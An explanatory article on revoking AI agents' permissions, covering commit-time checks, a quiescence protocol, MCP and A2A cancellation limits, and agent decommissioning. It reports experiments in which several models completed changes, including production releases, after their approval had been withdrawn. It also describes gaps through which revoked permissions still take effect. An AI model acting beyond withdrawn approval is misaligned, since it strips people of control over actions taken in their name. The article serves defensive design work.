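The hotel did check the woman's permission on Monday. Checking again at six would have caught her change of mind but, as with the disable flag, she could still have withdrawn her permission between that check and the action.

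Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Does Authorization End?*, found such a gap in Kafka, software that passes streams of records between programs through servers called brokers. He paused a write just after its permission check, deleted the permission, and waited until every broker had applied the change. When he resumed the write, it still went through. The brokers had correctly reported that they would refuse later requests, but that report did not cover a write they had already checked.

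His remedy, Effect Fence, blocks new uses of the permission and doesn't report the revocation as complete until earlier writes have finished. The person revoking the permission learns when the last of those writes has finished but can't stop any of them from taking effect. In a test system with a fixed set of brokers, Effect Fence closed the gap for ordinary writes without blocking unrelated requests.

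Sometimes a tool offers no way to check that what an agent reviewed is still current when its request takes effect. For example, somebody might edit a proposed code change on GitHub after an agent has reviewed it but before it is merged. GitHub's own interface lets the caller name the version it reviewed and refuses the merge if that version is no longer the latest. The tool Santos-Grueiro tested for connecting agents to GitHub had no such option. Reading the version number repeatedly doesn't help, because it can change after the last reading.

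### Commit-time authorization

In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) proposes a stricter rule for language-model agents. He collected 17 security advisories for faults that the makers of three agent products had fixed. In 12, the product did something that the person's approval didn't cover. In the other five, an approval stayed in force after something it depended on had changed, such as the contents of an approved script.

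Under commit-time authorization, the service that makes an action take effect must find one complete, current justification for that exact action. If the woman's agent is about to send a letter, the service checks that:

1. her approval is still in force;
2. the facts it depended on still hold, for example that the draft hasn't changed since she read it;
3. anything the letter was waiting for has finished, such as a second person's approval;
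4. the text and recipient are the ones she approved;
5. nobody has cancelled the run that is sending it.

All five answers must belong to the same justification. Suppose she approves version 7 of the letter, then version 8, and then withdraws only the second approval. If the service checks separately for an approval that is in force and an approval that names the current version, the approval for version 7 could satisfy the first check and the withdrawn approval could satisfy the second. The service would then send version 8, which no remaining approval covers.

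Santos-Grueiro's monitor, CommitGate, gets signed statements, which the agent can't alter, from the services responsible for each fact. It then selects a justification in which the statements all belong together. The service that carries out the action rechecks this justification and makes the change in a single indivisible operation. The action fails if the woman has already withdrawn her permission, but a later withdrawal doesn't undo it.

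Stopping an action after its approval is withdrawn is harder when one service holds the approval and another makes the change, because neither can lock the other's records. In that case, CommitGate relies on the approval service to issue a single-use permit for the exact action, and the other service uses up the permit as it makes the change. Like a signed token, the permit can remain valid after the approval is withdrawn. If the permit lasts ten seconds and each service's clock is accurate to within half a second, the action could take effect up to 11 seconds after the permit is issued.

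Santos-Grueiro compared five arrangements using separate approval and ticket services. The result was the same in all 15 runs of each case.

| Arrangement | Approval withdrawn before a recheck | Approval withdrawn just after a recheck |
|---|---|---|
| No check | Change applied | Change applied |
| Ticket service checks only that the ticket hasn't changed | Change applied | Change applied |
| Requesting program checks the approval again | Refused | Change applied |
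| Recheck of both services, separate from the write | Refused | Change applied |
| CommitGate with a single-use permit | Refused | Refused |

In the last case, the approval service refused to issue the permit. These runs didn't include a withdrawal after the service had issued a permit. He tested that only with simulated time.

### Whether the model notices the change

He also tested whether models would stop by themselves. Five models worked through 18 artificial tasks, with instructions to make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. The approval or another necessary fact changed during each task, and the model either received no signal, received a notice, or had a tool for checking the current status. The table shows how often the model completed the task with an unauthorized change when the service didn't check.

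| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Fable's totals are smaller because its provider refused some of the requests. Without a signal, a model could have discovered only 14 of the 36 changes, using its ordinary reading tools. GPT still went ahead in eight of those 14 cases, and Gemma in 13. The status tool helped GPT most because GPT checked the status after the change in 34 of 36 runs, while Sonnet did so in only 12.

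Even a notice can come too late to stop a change. Twelve of Qwen's 15 unauthorized completions after a notice happened because it had requested the preparation and the change together, before the notice could reach it. In a test with LangChain's approval pause, the facts changed after the model made its request but before the framework carried it out, and LangChain applied all 28 pending changes without authority. The model had no turn in which to reconsider, so only a check at the commit point could have stopped those changes.

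Santos-Grueiro also had agents fix software bugs and publish the results after he had silently withdrawn their approval. For GPT, Fable and Sonnet, a service that didn't check the approval published all 12 fixes to production, while one that did check refused all 12. After 11 of those refusals, the agent followed its instructions and published to a staging area, a trial version of the system for which it had separate approval. All the code from these models passed its tests, so a score based on tests alone would have missed the unauthorized releases.

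CommitGate added less than a millisecond on average to operations that took about 50 milliseconds. Refusals can be a bigger problem than this delay. When 16 requests tried to change the same ticket at once, the first one created a new version and the other 15 failed because their approvals were for the old one. An approval tied to a whole document can also fail after someone corrects a typo in an unrelated paragraph. Tying it to the relevant part avoids this, but someone has to decide which facts are relevant, and the service won't check any that they leave out.

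The check also has to use the current record. In an experiment in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (2026), agents used a file service and a database through a gateway. When the revocation reached the component that enforced it, the component refused all 31 later calls. When the revocation didn't reach that component, agents still made changes in 16 of 20 runs, 145 in total. The experiment doesn't estimate how often revocations fail to arrive in practice.

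### Root-scoped quiescence

A commit-time check applies to one action at one service. The woman's trip may involve a hotel, a payment company and an airline, and she wants to know when none of them can do anything more under the permission she gave on Monday. Zhu and Wang call that original permission a root. Their term for the condition she wants is root-scoped quiescence, which means that no new action can take effect under the root and that there is a record of every relevant action that took effect before each service closed to it. Work under other people's permissions may continue.

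If her permission is at epoch 4, their protocol works like this:

1. A central ledger ends epoch 4 and advances to epoch 5. In the same operation, it fixes the list of services that must respond and the list of messages already sent between them under epoch 4.
2. From that moment, the issuer refuses to create, pass on or enlarge any permission under epoch 4. Work already at the services can still go ahead.
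3. Each service puts a fence at its commit point and refuses any later action under epoch 4. If the hotel's fence goes up at 12:03, a booking it accepted at 12:02 stands, and the hotel must issue a receipt for it. The six o'clock job fails.
4. Each service finds the remaining carriers and closes them, or moves them to an independent permission that is still valid.
5. The coordinator matches every message between services with exactly one outcome: the recipient accepted it, a fence refused it, or it expired.
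6. A separate verifier checks the evidence and returns one of three answers.

"Quiescent" means all the evidence is present and nothing remains open. "Not quiescent" means the verifier has found a specific problem, such as a job that can still run. "Indeterminate" means it has found no such problem but lacks the evidence to rule one out. Neither of the last two results changes to "quiescent" without new evidence, however much time passes.

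Step 5 is necessary because empty queues don't prove that the work is over. Here the hotel has just passed a $50 deposit to the payment company:

| Time | Event | Hotel's queue | In transit | Payment company's queue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11:59:58 | Hotel sends the charge | Empty | 1 | Empty |
| 12:00:00 | Ledger ends epoch 4 | Empty | 1 | Empty |
| 12:00:01 | Hotel reports on its queue | Empty | 1 | Empty |
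| 12:00:02 | Payment company reports on its queue | Empty | 1 | Empty |
| 12:00:05 | The charge arrives | Empty | 0 | 1 |

Both reports are accurate, but the charge is still in transit. If the hotel has recorded "transfer 81 sent" and the payment company has no outcome for it, the verifier can see that the transfer is unaccounted for. Counting messages wouldn't be reliable enough, because if the hotel sends transfers 81 and 82, and the payment company receives 81 twice but never receives 82, both sides count two.

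### What the tests of the protocol covered

Zhu and Wang proved that the verifier never wrongly returns "quiescent" if their assumptions hold. The main assumptions are that the list of services is complete, that every protected action passes through a fence, and that the services report honestly.

They also built a small version and ran 17 test cases. In the main comparison, a separate process acknowledged a cancellation and then submitted an action it had scheduled earlier.

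| Intervention | Runs | Late action |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation only | 2 | Accepted |
| Cancellation and a new epoch, but no fence | 1 | Accepted |
| Cancellation, a new epoch and a fence | 2 | Refused |

The fence therefore caused the difference. It also worked after a restart and against a process that had loaded the records before the revocation. All 17 cases ended as Zhu and Wang had specified, and a separately written checker confirmed every result. Zhu and Wang then altered the recorded traces in 44 ways, such as moving a message past the end of the epoch, and recomputed the checksums so that the files still looked intact. The checker rejected all 44 alterations.

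These results show that the small version follows its rules in the cases Zhu and Wang chose. It ran without any live provider, and its actions were only entries in a local record. The tests therefore don't show whether a real hotel or mail service could supply the necessary receipts, or how long a revocation across several companies would take. A working trial would need each company to add a fence and report on its carriers, which is probably harder than building the verifier.

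### What MCP and A2A promise about cancellation

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting AI applications to tools. Its July 2026 version treats ordinary requests and long-running tasks differently. According to Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026), a server should stop working on an ordinary request when it receives a cancellation for that request. The server may ignore the cancellation if it doesn't recognise the request, has already finished it or can't cancel it.

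The guarantee is weaker for longer work. Under *Tasks*, an extension to the Model Context Protocol, the server must acknowledge a cancellation but is "not obligated to actually stop the work". The task may still show as "working" and may finish normally. Vaswani (2026), in *Handle long-running MCP tool calls with the MCP Tasks extension*, notes that the November 2025 version answered a cancellation with the task's state, whereas the new one returns only an acknowledgement.

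The extension also lets an application delete its own record of a task as soon as it sends the cancellation. An application that did this could tell the woman that it had cancelled her booking and never detect that the booking went through. It would be better to keep the task's number and check the status until the task ends. Even a final status of "cancelled" describes only that task, which may have started other work before it stopped.

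Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol for agents to give one another tasks. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* includes a Cancel Task operation, which Zhu and Wang describe as an attempt to cancel that doesn't guarantee the work has ended. According to Google Cloud's *Method*, a reference page for Google's version, developers should expect "no more task updates" if the agent supports cancellation. But an agent that sends no updates may still be acting. A2A also lets agents work together without revealing their plans or tools, so the woman's agent may be unable to see what another agent has left running.

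These limited promises are reasonable, since a server can't guarantee that it will stop work that has already passed its commit point. Applications create a danger when they present an acknowledgement as proof that the work has stopped.

### Services with no fence and no status query

Some services can't provide even indirect proof. Suppose the airline accepts a request but offers no way to ask about it, block it or set a time after which it can't run. The airline might have dropped the request, or it might issue a ticket tonight. If nobody outside the airline can tell which, Zhu and Wang's verifier has to answer "indeterminate". If many services are like this, the woman will get that answer most of the time, though she will still know which company to phone.

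Before a traveller delegates a ticket purchase to an agent, she can reduce the problem of work continuing after she withdraws permission. If her own gateway holds the airline credential and delays the purchase until the last moment, she can stop the purchase there until then. If the airline enforces an expiry time on the permission, she can also check after that time whether the ticket was bought and rely on the answer, provided that the expiry applies to work the airline has already accepted.

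A lost connection creates the same uncertainty about a single payment. If the agent submits a $300 deposit and gets no reply, trying again could pay twice. In *AID-Guard* (2026), the component that holds the credential can look up the result without resubmitting the payment. If the payment didn't go through, the component installs a fence to stop a delayed copy of the original from taking effect, and then makes the permission available for another attempt. This works only if the provider offers both a lookup and a fence.

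### Reversing what has already happened

A fence prevents further actions but doesn't reverse earlier ones. If the payment company accepted the $50 deposit before its fence was in place, the verifier can return "quiescent" even though the money is gone. Zhu and Wang treat recovering the money as a separate task that needs its own permission.

Revoking everything at once may remove the agent's power to cancel the hotel room. The woman should first withdraw its permission to book and pay, then either cancel the room herself or give the agent a new permission that covers only that cancellation. If she thinks an intruder controls the agent, she should cancel the room herself.

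### Evidence that an agent has been retired

An organization retiring an agent for good has to find anything that still carries the agent's permissions, which may have built up over months. In IT Brew's *How to decommission an AI agent*, Guy Bourgault of the technology company Concentrix recommends examining the agent's last 60 days of activity to see what it does and which people and other agents depend on it. Shanti Greene of AnswerRocket advises staff to revoke the agent's keys for outside services at the providers.

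Will Pocknell of Insight points out that a search for keys could miss a trust setting between cloud services. An administrator may have configured Google Cloud to trust tokens from Microsoft's identity service, Entra, so that the agent could work in both. Revoking one token leaves that setting in place, so someone has to remove it too.

Bourgault would deactivate an agent without deleting it, and keep its prompts and other materials in case the organization needs it back. Pocknell describes cleaning up almost as if the agent had never existed. The organization can keep the materials as long as the archive contains no working credentials and nothing in it can start by itself. It should also keep the evidence of the shutdown, which for the woman's trip might look like this:

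```
permission:       weekend trip, epoch 4 ended Tuesday 12:00
hotel:            fence at 12:03; confirmation job removed
payment company:  fence at 12:04; transfer 81 accepted at 12:00, $50 charged
airline:          one request sent; no fence, expiry or status query
result:           indeterminate
```

From the record, she can see that she needs to ask for $50 back and call the airline, which she couldn't learn from a line saying "agent deleted". For an older agent, the list of services needs to come from every permission it ever received as well as its recent activity, because a 60-day audit could miss a timer that renews a subscription once a year.
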